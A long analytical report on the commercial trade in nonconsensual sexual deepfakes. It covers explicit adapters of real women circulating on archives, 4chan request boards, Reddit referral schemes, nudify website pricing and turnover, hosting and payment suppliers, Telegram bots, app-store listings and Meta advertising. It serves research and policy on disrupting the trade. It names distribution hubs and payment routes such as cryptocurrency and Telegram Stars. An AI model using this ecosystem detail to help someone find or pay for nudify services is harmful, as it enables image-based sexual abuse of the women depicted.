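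Links that users shared on the request board in early 2026 are better evidence of what happened to the deleted models. Cui and colleagues followed these links and the ones in the guides, and found 4,216 models still available to download. Uploaders described 1,451 of them as explicit, and 864 of those were adapters trained on a particular person. Almost all of these people were female celebrities.

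A single archive, which the researchers do not name, offered 98.7 percent of the explicit models. Nearly all the models there had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. About 63 percent had been unavailable on the original site at least once, but visitors could still download them from the archive. Deleting a model from a repository had therefore not removed it from circulation, although it may have reduced the number of people who found it. The archive may itself be a chokepoint, since so many links lead to it. But its share may partly reflect where the guides' writers chose to send readers, and anyone who has saved the files could set up another archive.

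Users also keep making adapters of people who have recently come to public attention. *Abusing Athletes*, which López G. wrote for the research firm Graphika, describes how skilled 4chan users answered requests for sexual images of female athletes during the 2026 Winter Olympics. These users also shared adapters of several athletes and a local newsreader through a file-sharing site.

### Private people as targets

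Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 items of synthetic intimate imagery in 41 days of posts, made up of 15,902 images and 8,203 videos. Of these items, 55.8 percent showed someone who was not a celebrity. They compare this with 4.7 percent in earlier work and conclude that abuse has moved from public figures to people users know.

It gives no source for the 4.7 percent figure, which may be a mistake. Han and colleagues found that 95.3 percent of the people they looked up on MrDeepFakes were women, leaving exactly 4.7 percent. The study's closest figure to a share of non-celebrities is 14 percent. MrDeepFakes also had a celebrities-only rule, which the request board lacks, so even a correct comparison would show mainly that the two sites differ. To show a shift, researchers would need to measure the same place at two dates. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had already found that most requests on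 this board concerned private individuals in a period that began in late 2024, which suggests that any change happened earlier.

The 55.8 percent is uncertain. Cui and colleagues used a language model to decide whether each person was a celebrity, and it was right for 88 of 100 test images. If all its errors went in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 44 percent or as high as 68 percent. Their software did not check whether each person existed, so it probably counted invented people as private. This may not matter much, because people on the board mostly ask for pictures of someone in particular. The Winter Olympics took place during the 41 days, and the extra demand for images of athletes may have lowered the share of private people.

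The requests are better evidence of people's intentions. About 75 percent of the 16,876 requests concerned someone who was not a celebrity. Of these, 22 percent got an answer, compared with 25 percent of requests for celebrities. Sellers and moderators on MrDeepFakes influenced who became a target, whereas requesters on 4chan could post a photograph of anyone.

The material is also fairly direct evidence that offenders use open models. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each wholly synthetic image. It attributed 42 percent of these images to the Stable Diffusion family and two-thirds of the videos to one family of open video models, but they did not test how often it named the right model. Closed models also came up in the discussion that Medeiros and colleagues followed, where Grok accounted for 13 percent of the mentions of models.

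Removing adapters from repositories probably protects celebrities more than private people. The version of Stable Diffusion with the most shared adapters accounted for 36 percent of the celebrity images but only 18 percent of the others. Newer tools can work from a single photograph, so an offender often doesn't need an adapter of the victim. Some people still train them, and one 4chan user claimed to have made adapters of every girl he knew.

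### From free images to paid commissions

Cui and colleagues counted 61 named producers on the request board who had each posted at least five items. Together they posted 4,981 items, and the most active posted 780. These 61 producers account for only 21 percent of all items, although the paper describes the community as running on a small core. About 91 percent of posts on the board were anonymous, so the remaining items may have come from the same people or from hundreds of others.

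The core's influence on demand is also hard to measure. Active producers started all five of the threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the most active producer opened new threads. Cui and colleagues believe that these producers create demand. But some requesters may have gathered where they were most likely to get an answer, and would otherwise have posted elsewhere on the board. Producers clearly influenced the choice of targets. Six of the top ten producers opened threads with rules, and some accepted only requests targeting private people. Some also asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, which exposes her to further harm.

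Some producers gave contact details for private messaging services, where they offered custom work, usually for a fee. Their free images served as advertising, much as sellers' replies did on MrDeepFakes. Cui and colleagues saw the offers but not the sales, so they cannot say what the producers earned or how many requesters became customers.

4chan users teach adapter training for free, and freelancers sell it as a service on Fiverr, an ordinary freelance marketplace. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of sexual AI work on the site, some of them for custom adapters that produce explicit images. About 75 percent of the sellers had joined in 2025. Many offers were for material to sell on subscription sites such as OnlyFans, where the person depicted may be invented or may be the customer, so only some of this work is likely to be abuse. Even so, 88 percent of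 the offers broke Fiverr's rules.

### Referral credits on Reddit

Medeiros and colleagues used a narrower method for Reddit, where long posts on mixed subjects confused their classifier. They read 400 posts and comments with links, listed 54 commercial nudify apps, and searched the whole collection for the apps' names. They found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned one of them, and a check of 400 of these found one error. The share of a community's posts and comments that mentioned an app ranged from 2 percent in the largest community to 42 percent in one with fewer than 1,000 posts and comments.

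Two-thirds of the mentions came with a referral link, a web address containing a code that identifies the person who shared it. One service offered two free credits when a friend bought some, so it rewarded promotion only after a sale, with pictures that cost it almost nothing to make. An article published by USENIX describes affiliate programs on nudify websites that instead pay recruiters in money, with commissions of up to 50 percent.

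The credits attracted many occasional promoters. About 1,000 people shared referral links, an average of 2.4 times each, and even the ten most active did so on fewer than 15 days. More than a quarter of those who mentioned an app posted links to several, so they had little loyalty to any one. Promoters often added their links to already popular posts, and one post in July attracted more than 380 replies containing referral links. Some accounts replied up to ten times in quick succession, which suggests that bots posted some of the links. Users also agreed to open one another's links to collect credits, so the number of links overstates the number of new customers.

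Suspending individual promoters would therefore achieve little, because most had posted only once or twice and others could easily replace them. The reward that drew them all is a better target, and one app provides some evidence for this. It was the most frequently mentioned app on Reddit until October 2025, when its operator changed the terms of service so that it could end any reward program and remove credits from users' accounts. Mentions then fell sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits.

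This before-and-after comparison covers a single app, and the operator made the change in its own interest. A technical failure or a block by a messaging platform in the same month could have had the same effect. The result also concerns advertising, not use. People who had promoted the app for credits had less reason to mention it once the credits were at risk, but existing customers may have kept buying. Some users moved to other apps. When one Reddit user asked in October why a Telegram service had stopped working, someone replied with a referral link to an alternative.

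Reddit could block referral links across all its communities at once, without waiting for operators to change their terms. The links follow recognizable patterns, which is how Medeiros and colleagues found them. Blocking them would remove the reward for posting without anyone needing to identify the promoters. There was little sign of enforcement during the study, and none of the ten most active promoters had been banned from any of the communities where they posted.

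## Nudify websites: prices, payment and hosting

The services that Reddit users promoted in return for free credits offer a free trial and sell packs of credits, much like other small online shops. The first well-known product of this kind, DeepNude, appeared in June 2019. Its creator withdrew it within days, after press coverage, but copies kept circulating.

By 2023 the trade consisted of competing websites. *'Nudify' apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023) reported that the research firm Graphika had counted 34 providers, and that 24 million people visited such sites in September of that year. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and online abuse, made a similar count in March 2026. Its *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers 181 websites, which together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month. The busiest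 had more than 9 million.

These two counts are a poor measure of growth. ISD included face-swap sites, video generators and general image editors if they could make sexual images from an uploaded photograph. It also followed links from one site to the next, which probably led it to smaller businesses. Graphika's providers averaged about 700,000 visitors each, while the 160 ISD sites with traffic data averaged about 250,000. Both totals count people once for each site they visit, and ISD's figures are estimates from a commercial traffic model.

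Traffic estimates depend heavily on which sites are counted. Indicator, a news outlet that covers online deception, tracks ten of the top nudify sites. Its *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* puts their traffic at just over 10 million visits in October 2025. The ten busiest sites on ISD's list had 161 million visits from December to February, or about 54 million a month. Traffic is unlikely to have grown fivefold in two months, so most of the difference must come from which sites each group included. The trade has probably grown since 2023, but nobody has counted the same kinds of site in the same way then and now.

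### What customers buy

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of nudify websites. The researchers collected 24 sites from campaign groups and from articles ranking the "top" nudify apps. Four had disappeared by July 2024, and they went through the other 20 as a new customer would, recording what each page offered. Two researchers worked through the first ten sites separately and agreed closely (kappa of 0.88, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and one then did the rest. They uploaded no photographs and bought nothing, so their results describe what the sites advertised, and the actual pictures may have been worse.

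Fourteen of the 20 sites offered something for free. Eight of these nudified a photograph for free but blurred or watermarked the result, so the customer had to pay to see it properly. More than a year later, Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found the same approach on ten leading sites, which gave visitors a few free images and then required them to buy credits.

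On the 19 automated sites, the cheapest paid plan averaged $0.31 an image, ranging from $0.06 to $1.00. Eight of these sites sold subscriptions whose higher tiers unlocked more functions, seven sold subscriptions that came with cheaper credits, and four charged one price for everything, on average $16 a month. The twentieth site employed people to make the images with AI tools and charged at least $20 for each, about 65 times the automated average.

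ISD describes services that sold pictures for as little as $1, but its list of typical prices also includes credits at $0.10 to $0.50 per picture. The lower prices probably apply to bulk purchases, since packs of credits started at about $10. A customer who wants one picture may therefore have to buy enough credits for dozens, and can use the rest on photographs of other people.

Sites charged extra for speed and better quality, and seven charged extra to remove the watermark. Nine of the 20 also offered pictures more explicit than a simple nude. By mid-2025, more and more services could turn a single photograph into a short video, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*. Earlier, a video on MrDeepFakes cost $87.50 on average and required many pictures of the target.

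Some sites also charged for privacy features, which protected only the customer. Two charged customers to delete their past images, while four charged to keep them. Of the 17 sites where the researchers could open an account, only one let them close it, and none explained what happened to the uploaded photographs.

Half of the sites mentioned that the customer needed the consent of the person in the picture, but none checked for it. Nineteen specialized in pictures of women. British law has required effective age checks on sites with pornography since July 2025, but only two of the 163 sites on ISD's list that opened from Britain on 1 April 2026 had them. Another 61 had only a button for visitors to click, and 100 had no check.

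### Estimating the turnover

Nudify websites are not known to publish accounts, so outsiders have to estimate their income. Lakatos led a study of 85 of these sites for Indicator, which believes it produced the first estimate of the trade's overall turnover. Ding and colleagues give the result as more than $36 million, or about $3 million a month if the figure is annual.

Estimating turnover from outside requires three quantities:

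yearly turnover = monthly visitors × share who buy × average purchase × 12.

Only the number of visitors is visible from outside, and then only as a modelled figure. ISD's 40.1 million monthly visitors provide a rough check. If each buyer spent $10 a month, about the price of the smallest common pack, then

40.1 million × 0.75% × $10 × 12 ≈ $36 million.

So fewer than one visitor in a hundred would have to buy. That is plausible for a site with free trials, but so are lower and higher shares. The same calculation gives $12 million a year if 0.25 percent of visitors buy and $96 million if 2 percent do, and nobody outside the companies knows the true share. The calculation also uses a later and longer list of sites than the 85 that Lakatos studied. It supports a turnover in the tens of millions of dollars but not any particular figure.

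One prominent service advertises that it has paid affiliates $2.6 million in commission. ISD found that the rate was up to 40 percent, so affiliates would have brought in at least $6.5 million in sales if the claim is true. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* reports that the firm could not verify the claim. The service uses the figure to recruit affiliates, which gives it a reason to exaggerate.

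Automation made the pictures much cheaper, but even the lowest of these estimates is far above the roughly $73,000 that sellers on MrDeepFakes could have earned from publicly visible requests over the life of the site.

### The companies behind the websites

ISD ran an automated survey of the technical records of all 181 sites and repeatedly found the same few companies. ISD stresses that nothing suggests these companies know what the sites sell.

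| What the site uses | Leading supplier | Sites (of 181) | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery network, which relays pages and absorbs attacks | Cloudflare | 104 | The site is exposed until another network accepts it |
| Hosting for the pages that customers see | Vercel | 28 | The site goes offline until the operator moves it |
| Registration of the web address | Namecheap | 65 | The address may stop working, and customers have to find a new one |
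| Tool for managing advertising and visitor statistics | Google | 93 | The operator knows less about customers |

Cloudflare and Vercel together served almost three-quarters of the sites. Lakatos's earlier study found a similar share, with Amazon and Cloudflare providing hosting or delivery for 62 of 85 sites. Cole (2026) reported in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* that Cloudflare, Google and the privacy company Proton were among the dominant suppliers to sites that publish the finished images.

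Some of this concentration reflects the size of the suppliers. Cloudflare serves a large part of the whole web, so it would appear often in a list of any kind of website. The suppliers may also overlap. Google issued 58 percent of the digital certificates that let browsers connect to the sites securely, which is almost exactly Cloudflare's share of the sites. Delivery networks commonly obtain certificates for their customers, so Cloudflare may have obtained many of these from Google. If so, intervening at Cloudflare and at Google would reach largely the same sites.

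ISD argues that a few decisions by Cloudflare, Namecheap or Google could disrupt much of the trade, but adds that operators could quickly move elsewhere. How easily they can move matters more than the initial disruption in deciding whether these companies are chokepoints. Web addresses and hosting were also cheap to replace in the spam trade, and nudify operators have built their sites with standard tools that make moving easy.

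Cloudflare may be more useful as a source of information about where these sites are hosted. Its network sits between visitors and the operator's own server, so outsiders often cannot see where that server is. ISD's survey therefore does not establish who hosts many of the 104 sites behind Cloudflare. Cloudflare has to know where to fetch the pages, and a court or regulator that obtained this information could then approach the host and perhaps the person paying for the hosting.

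Many sites also let customers sign in with an account they already have. Google's sign-in button appeared on 12 of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined in July 2024, 53 of the 85 in the Lakatos study and six of the ten that Indicator checked in late 2025. The samples differed, but the share was about 60 percent in each, which suggests that Google had not withdrawn its sign-in service from the trade as a whole.

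An operator would probably lose few customers without the Google sign-in button, since most sites also accepted an email address and four of the 20 let visitors make images without signing in. Still, the button saves customers a step and makes a site look like an established business, and Google can disable it on every site at once without a court order.

### How many operators there are

Nudify websites outnumber their operators. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) traced four of the largest sites to one loosely affiliated network. The four sites together had tens of millions of visits in four months.

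ISD looked for similar links by examining 28 of the busier sites in its sample by hand. Registration records helped little because 144 of the 181 sites used a privacy service to hide the owner's name. ISD also compared the small icons that browsers display beside a page's title, and identical icons pointed to at least 12 groups of websites. It found five more groups that shared an internet address, five matches between contact emails and three cases where the terms of service named the same business.

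A shared contact email or company name is good evidence that sites have a common owner. A shared internet address is weaker evidence because hosting companies often serve many unrelated customers from one address. This is especially true for ten sites that had the same address at Vercel. Identical icons may mean only that one business supplies another. Five of the 20 sites in the study by Gibson and colleagues sold access to their image generator for $20 to $299 a month, so that other people could open a nudify website without having a model.

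This wholesale trade could matter more than the number of owners. If many shops depend on a few generators, closing one generator would stop all the shops that use it, whereas closing a shop would only send its customers to another. Nobody has mapped which sites buy from which. Gibson and colleagues report that many operators described their sites as built on open models. Although these are the operators' own claims, they are better evidence than timing alone for a link between open models and nudify services. Open models would also let a shop that lost its supplier eventually set up its own generator.

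An operator with several websites can also survive the loss of one. ISD found operators who used different sites for different groups of customers, such as by sexual orientation or language, and ISD thought the extra sites also served as backups. Counting closed websites would therefore overstate the effect on the business.

Courts may be unable to act against an operator even after he is identified. ISD found the names of 14 companies behind the sites, in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. None was both registered in a single country and transparent about its ownership. One of the busiest sites was registered in both England and Belize, and its terms placed it under Estonian law.

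### Card logos and other ways to pay

A nudify website can display a Visa logo to reassure customers without having an account for taking Visa payments. ISD found Visa's name or branding on 19 of the 181 sites and Mastercard's on 14, but did not check whether either card worked. It also found references to the payment companies Square, Stripe and PayPal on 39, 27 and 20 sites, respectively. Only two of the Stripe references were pieces of the company's software, and the other 25 were mentions on the page. The Square count may also include ordinary uses of the word "square" on these picture-editing sites.

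ISD looked closely at 28 sites and found that some used a cryptocurrency intermediary, so the customer paid by card but the operator received cryptocurrency. Lakatos similarly found that some sites took card payments through PayPal, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase or Telegram, either directly or through a go-between. The card networks may then have no direct relationship with the nudify service, and the intermediary becomes the company that could stop the payment.

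How common cryptocurrency is depends on how the researchers looked for it.

| Payment method | Gibson and colleagues, 20 sites, July 2024 | ISD, 181 sites, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 17 (85%) | 24 (13%) |
| PayPal | 8 (40%) | 20 (11%) |
| Credit cards | 7 (35%) | Visa 19 (10%), Mastercard 14 (8%) |

The table does not show that the trade gave up cryptocurrency. Gibson and colleagues checked each site by hand, whereas ISD used a program that searched for names and payment addresses. ISD acknowledges that the program missed sites that create a new address for every sale. The hand count is therefore the better guide, although it covers few sites and the paper gives the figure as 17 in one place and 16 in another.

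Cryptocurrency was already the most common payment method in 2024. Four sites gave customers who used it a discount of 10 to 20 percent, so operators must value it highly. Five accepted only cryptocurrency. Without comparable figures from earlier years, it is unclear whether operators started with cryptocurrency or switched to it because card companies had rejected them.

If every card company and PayPal had withdrawn in July 2024, 17 of the 20 sites could still have taken payments. But the effect would have depended more on how many customers switched to the remaining payment methods. Many customers did not switch when vDOS and Civitai lost conventional payments. A discount for using other methods also suggests that some customers need persuading, and cutting off cards would leave those who were not persuaded without their preferred way to pay.

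Some sites and many Telegram bots accept Telegram Stars, a currency sold inside the messaging app. Apple and Google process many Stars purchases, so the customer pays a familiar company and never gives the nudify service a card number. At least four of the 28 sites that ISD examined closely accepted Stars. Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps in their stores, yet they process payments for Stars that customers then spend on nudify services. Telegram can identify these transactions because it sees who receives the Stars, but Apple and Google cannot easily do so because people also buy Stars for ordinary uses.

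Test purchases made the case against spam shops strong, but neither Gibson and colleagues nor ISD bought anything from nudify sites. ISD reasonably decided that it could not justify paying the operators. As a result, no published list shows which banks serve the trade, or how many do. Card networks could find out with a few test purchases. However, the complaints procedure that hurt counterfeit software sellers depended on brand owners, so a woman whose photograph someone has uploaded could not use it in the same way.

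### Telegram bots

A nudify service can use a Telegram bot, an automated account that answers messages, instead of a website. The customer sends the bot a photograph in a chat and receives the result there. Prices generally start at about $1 after a few free attempts.

ISD collected 901 links to Telegram channels, groups and bots, mostly from social media posts, and discarded those with no clear connection to the trade. That left 148, including at least 36 bots that made the images. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not see private groups. Some bots belong to the websites. Bellingcat found dozens of Telegram groups set up by the four linked sites, some with up to 800,000 followers.

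Nudify bots depend on Telegram more than nudify websites depend on Cloudflare. Telegram provides the customer's account, the chat and often the payment, and the bots cannot work anywhere else. Telegram is therefore well placed to stop them, but in practice it has not. ISD cites a 2024 Wired investigation, which found that Telegram appeared to remove nudify bots only after journalists had reported them, and that new ones quickly replaced them. Operators told customers in advance where to go if a bot disappeared, and other people kept up-to-date lists of working bots.

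The reports of quick replacement are consistent, but they contain few figures. Nobody has published how many days a typical bot was offline or what share of its customers found the new one. An operator could lose a third of its customers at each removal and still look resilient, because a new bot with a similar name would soon appear. Removing one bot at a time is also a weak test of what Telegram could do, since it could stop paying Stars to the operators, who would then have to find another way to charge.

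### What happens when a supplier withdraws

No published study appears to have measured how many nudify websites closed, how long they were offline, how much traffic they lost or how many came back after a sign-on provider, hosting company or card processor dropped them. Four of the 24 sites that Gibson and colleagues collected had gone by the time of the study, and 27 of the 181 sites that ISD surveyed did not respond properly, but neither team established why. Some of the 27 were probably still operating, because ISD notes that some sites were blocking automated visits.

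Indicator's traffic count is the closest thing to a before-and-after figure. Visits to the ten sites in its count were 4 percent higher in October 2025 than six months earlier, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act was signed during that period. Indicator attributes the steady traffic partly to the many technology companies that continued to serve the sites. This is plausible, but if few suppliers withdrew, the figure is not evidence of how a withdrawal would affect traffic. The count also has no comparison group, and a top-ten list tends to leave out sites that have failed.

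MrDeepFakes is a clearer example of a site losing a supplier, though it was a gallery and not a nudify service. Ding and colleagues quote a second reason for the closure from the site's closing notice: "data loss has made it impossible to continue operation". The data loss helps to explain why its operators did not simply move the site, as the owner of Kiwi Farms did with his own copy of the forum. Visitors came to MrDeepFakes for its videos, whereas a nudify service mainly needs a model, which it can replace. A nudify service that lost its data would lose little beyond customer accounts and unspent credits. The closure of MrDeepFakes is therefore weak evidence that losing its host would permanently close a nudify site.

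The withdrawal of cards is likely to do more damage, which can be roughly estimated using figures from other trades. If all $3 million of the trade's estimated monthly sales were card payments, and banks held back the usual 10 percent for 90 to 180 days, they would hold between $0.9 million and $1.8 million at any time. Operators who lost that money would have a one-time loss equal to 9 to 18 days of sales. A lasting fall in the number of buyers would cost much more, about $1.6 million every month if 53 percent of customers stopped buying, as Civitai's did. Both estimates are upper limits, since many sites already take cryptocurrency and some of their customers use it.

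Researchers could measure the effect of a supplier's withdrawal fairly easily by comparing the sites it dropped with similar sites that never used it. They would first have to group the sites by operator, because a customer who moved to another site with the same owner would otherwise look like one who had given up. Suppliers could help by publishing the dates on which they closed accounts, without naming the sites.

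Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence in Britain to create a synthetic intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to, so customers now break the law as well as people who publish the images. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, also makes it an offence to supply nudify tools. Four weeks before the Act became law, ISD checked the 163 sites that could be opened from Britain. Repeating the check from Britain and from a country without such a law would show whether operators or their suppliers had begun to block British customers, but not whether those customers had found another way in.

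## App stores and advertising for nudify apps

A nudify operator with a host and a way to take payment still has to attract customers. For December 2025 to February 2026, ISD estimated how people reached the ten busiest websites on its list.

| How visitors arrived | Visits (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, for example from a bookmark | 84.5 | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 | 25.0% |
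| Links on other websites (referrals) | 26.0 | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 | 3.6% |
| Display advertising, such as banners | 4.4 | 2.7% |

Traffic firms usually count a visit as direct when they cannot tell where it came from, so some of the 84.5 million direct visits may have come from links in private chats. Paid search results brought only 1,406 visits. Among social networks, YouTube sent the most visitors (1.82 million), followed by X (1.3 million) and Reddit (691,000), where promoters post referral links for free credits. Facebook and Instagram together sent 855,000. All of these figures are modelled estimates, more reliable as proportions than as counts.

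### Search results and commission

When ISD searched for nudify tools on Google, Bing and Yahoo, it found links to them on the first page of results each time. Many of the top results were articles recommending particular apps or Telegram bots, and some of these were on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. ISD also asked six chatbots, including Google's and Microsoft's, for a list of nudify apps, and all of them refused.

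Articles like these probably also account for some of the referral traffic, and their writers may have a financial reason to recommend a site. At least 12 of the 181 websites had a page recruiting affiliates, with commissions of up to 40 percent, and ISD saw signs of affiliate programs on several more. ISD did not establish which writers were affiliates, though one high-ranking article appeared in a publication about affiliate marketing.

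Affiliates who promote a nudify site on commission earn nothing if its customers cannot pay, so cutting off card payments could reduce the site's publicity as well as its sales. The closest evidence comes from Reddit, where users mostly stopped promoting one app once its operator could cancel their credits. At least one affiliate program also ran on standard tracking software sold to ordinary online shops. The software company could close the account, but the operator could probably find a replacement easily.

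### What the app stores found and removed

Apple's App Store rules prohibit overtly sexual material, and Google's Play Store rules specifically prohibit apps that claim to undress people. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American non-profit that investigates large technology companies, tested whether the stores enforced these rules. For its report *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, TTP searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and tested dozens of the top results, along with more apps from a list compiled by the broadcaster CNBC. The researchers used pictures of women who did not exist and only the apps' free features.

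The Tech Transparency Project found 64 apps that could digitally undress a woman in a photograph, with 55 on Google Play, 47 in Apple's App Store and 38 in both. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that people had downloaded them 705 million times and spent $117 million in them. Apple and Google take up to 30 percent of such spending, so their share could have been as much as $35 million.

These totals greatly overstate how much people used the apps to nudify anyone. Most were general tools for making videos or swapping faces, and AppMagic's figures include everyone who downloaded them for jokes, dance clips or talking avatars. The figures also cover each app's whole life, which may include years before it could make nude images. One of the apps, with more than 10 million downloads, lets people see themselves in different clothes. Its developer told TTP that he had not intended it for undressing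 people and had just released an update to prevent it. An app that offered templates for removing clothes had just over 10,000 downloads in almost a year, according to AppMagic.

TTP also defined nudify apps broadly. It counted apps that would put a woman in a bikini as well as those that would show her naked. It could not test some apps but counted them because their home screens advertised such pictures to paying customers.

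Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (October 2026) identified 135 apps with 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These totals are even less informative than January's. The list has about twice as many apps, but eight times the downloads and 33 times the revenue. The trade cannot have grown that much in nine months, so the October list must include some extremely popular general-purpose apps. If only 1 percent of the revenue came from people paying to nudify photographs, that would still be $39 million, slightly more than Lakatos's estimate for 85 nudify websites. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the app figure is a lifetime total and the website figure is probably annual. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the revenue actually came from nudifying.

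### Searches that led to nudify apps

The January report showed that such apps were in the stores. In April, Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* examined how easily a customer would come across them. Researchers set up new accounts, searched each store for seven terms and tested the first ten results for each term. Of the different apps they found, 18 of 46 in Apple's store (39 percent) and 20 of 49 on Google Play (41 percent) could digitally undress a woman.

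Both stores also suggested search terms as the researchers typed, which led to nine more apps in Apple's store and two in Google's. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was a paid advertisement for a nudify app. Two of the Google searches showed a row of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic. Google should have known about this, because 404 Media had reported promoted results for similar searches in 2024, according to its later article *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows*.

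The apps' developers had paid for this placement, so Apple and Google earned money from advertisements for apps that their own rules appeared to prohibit. The companies could make the apps less visible by no longer suggesting these search terms or selling advertisements against them. This would not require them to decide whether each app should be in the store. Neither company answered TTP's questions about why its search pointed to such apps.

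Apple and Google removed many of the apps, each time after outsiders had given them a list. After the January report, Google removed 31 apps and Apple said it had removed 28, although TTP counted 27. After the April report, Apple removed 15 and Google seven. In July, the San Francisco City Attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, according to *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026). Apple then removed several, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026). Telegram has similarly tended to remove nudify bots after journalists reported them.

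Some developers changed their apps to stay in the store. When TTP retested three of the January apps, they no longer made nude pictures but would still put a woman in a bikini. TTP considers this a breach of Google's rule against apps that degrade or objectify people. Google may be less strict. The lawyer for another app with bikini templates said Google had investigated the app and found that it complied fully. The change from nude pictures to bikini pictures is still a partial success for the people in the photographs, though it would not show up in a count of removed apps.

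### What a keyword search cannot find

In March 2026, ISD independently searched both stores for terms that operators commonly use to promote nudify apps and found many such apps. It repeated the search in June with the same terms and found none. ISD concluded that both stores had acted against apps openly marketed for undressing people.

That is the best available sign that the pressure worked, but it doesn't show what changed. The stores may have deleted the apps or stopped showing results for those words, or developers may have rewritten their descriptions and kept the same features. A keyword search cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it finds apps by what developers write about them.

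The October investigation suggests that many apps remained. TTP set up four test accounts for a 13-year-old boy. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026) reports that the researchers used broader search terms, including one for AI video generators. They found 135 apps with features for undressing people or swapping faces onto nude bodies. Parental controls on two of the accounts reduced the number, but the restricted Apple account could still download 24 and the restricted Google account 51, partly because the stores rely on developers to rate their own apps for age.

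Some developers hide the tool itself instead of just leaving a word out of the description. In November, Apple removed 19 apps that hid sexual deepfake tools behind ordinary features, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026). Reviewers who looked only at the description or the visible features would have approved them. To find such apps, the stores have to test what an app does after customers install it, and keep testing, because a developer can change it later.

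TTP also found that apps deleted from the stores continued to work on its test phones. Removal therefore mainly affects people who don't yet have the app, much as Civitai's ban mainly affected people who had not yet saved the models. But an app that processes photographs on its operator's server would stop working if that server shut down.

Researchers could use the January removals to test what happens when a store stops distributing an app. Of the 64 apps, 38 were in both stores. Where only one store removed an app, researchers could compare its daily downloads and revenue in the two stores before and after the removal. Few people would buy a different phone to get a nudify app, so few users should switch stores. AppMagic already estimates downloads and revenue, but no one appears to have published the comparison.

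### Meta's lawsuit

The advertising campaigns that researchers have documented best ran on Meta's platforms, Facebook and Instagram. In June 2025, Meta announced new measures to detect such advertisements and a lawsuit in Hong Kong against Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind the CrushAI apps (*Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps*, 2025). Meta already banned advertisements for nudify services, blocked links to their websites and hid results for certain search terms.

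Meta alleged that Joy Timeline HK, the maker of CrushAI, had run more than 87,000 advertisements that broke Meta's rules, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta sues Joy Timeline HK over alleged abuse of ad rules*. Meta asked the court for an injunction and $289,200, or about $3 for each advertisement, according to Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025). Bellingcat also found two more companies, one in Hong Kong and one in mainland China, that seemed to have links to the apps, so an order against Joy Timeline alone might not have stopped them.

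No judgment in the case appears to have been published as of early December 2026. The lawsuit's effect on CrushAI is therefore unknown, and any effect on other advertisers would have to come from the threat of being sued.

Advertisers continued after Meta's announcement. ISD found that one advertisement for a nudify tool had appeared more than 600 times in Britain between April and July 2025, a period spanning the announcement. Meta removed some copies, but others seem to have run for months. *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* reported that Indicator had found more than 10,000 advertisements before June 2025 and thousands of new ones afterwards. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reported another 4,431 from 4 December 2025. Some of these led to services that did not deliver the promised pictures, so part of the advertising was probably fraud against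 would-be customers.

Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* covers February to early September 2026 and counts 11,336 advertisements for nudify websites. Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent, but only after people had seen them. More than half, 5,909, promoted web addresses or advertisers that Indicator had previously reported to Meta. These counts cannot show whether advertising rose or fell after June 2025, because each depends on how hard the journalists looked. The repeat advertisers are more informative, because Meta needed no new technology to block addresses it already had.

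### Who places the advertisements

China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can advertise on them to people abroad. Meta sells nearly all of this advertising through 11 authorized agencies. In *Meta's Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* (July 2026), the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) used disclosures required by European Union law to trace advertisements to one of these agencies. It found 210 Facebook pages that named the agency as advertiser and payer and had run 30,800 advertisements for face-swap and other AI apps. Forty-three of the pages had run more than 7,600 advertisements for apps that TTP confirmed could nudify women. Meta had removed advertisements from 179 of the 210 pages, but at least two dozen kept advertising afterwards. After TTP published its findings, the agency said it had suspended new applications from nudify, face-swap and AI girlfriend services.

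The eleven agencies may be only a partial chokepoint, even for operators in China. TTP cites a Reuters investigation which found that the agencies can share their accounts with smaller firms, so they may not always know who their clients are. Operators elsewhere can advertise without the agencies. Only about 40 of the 11,336 advertisements in Indicator's sample seemed to be connected to the agency that TTP investigated.

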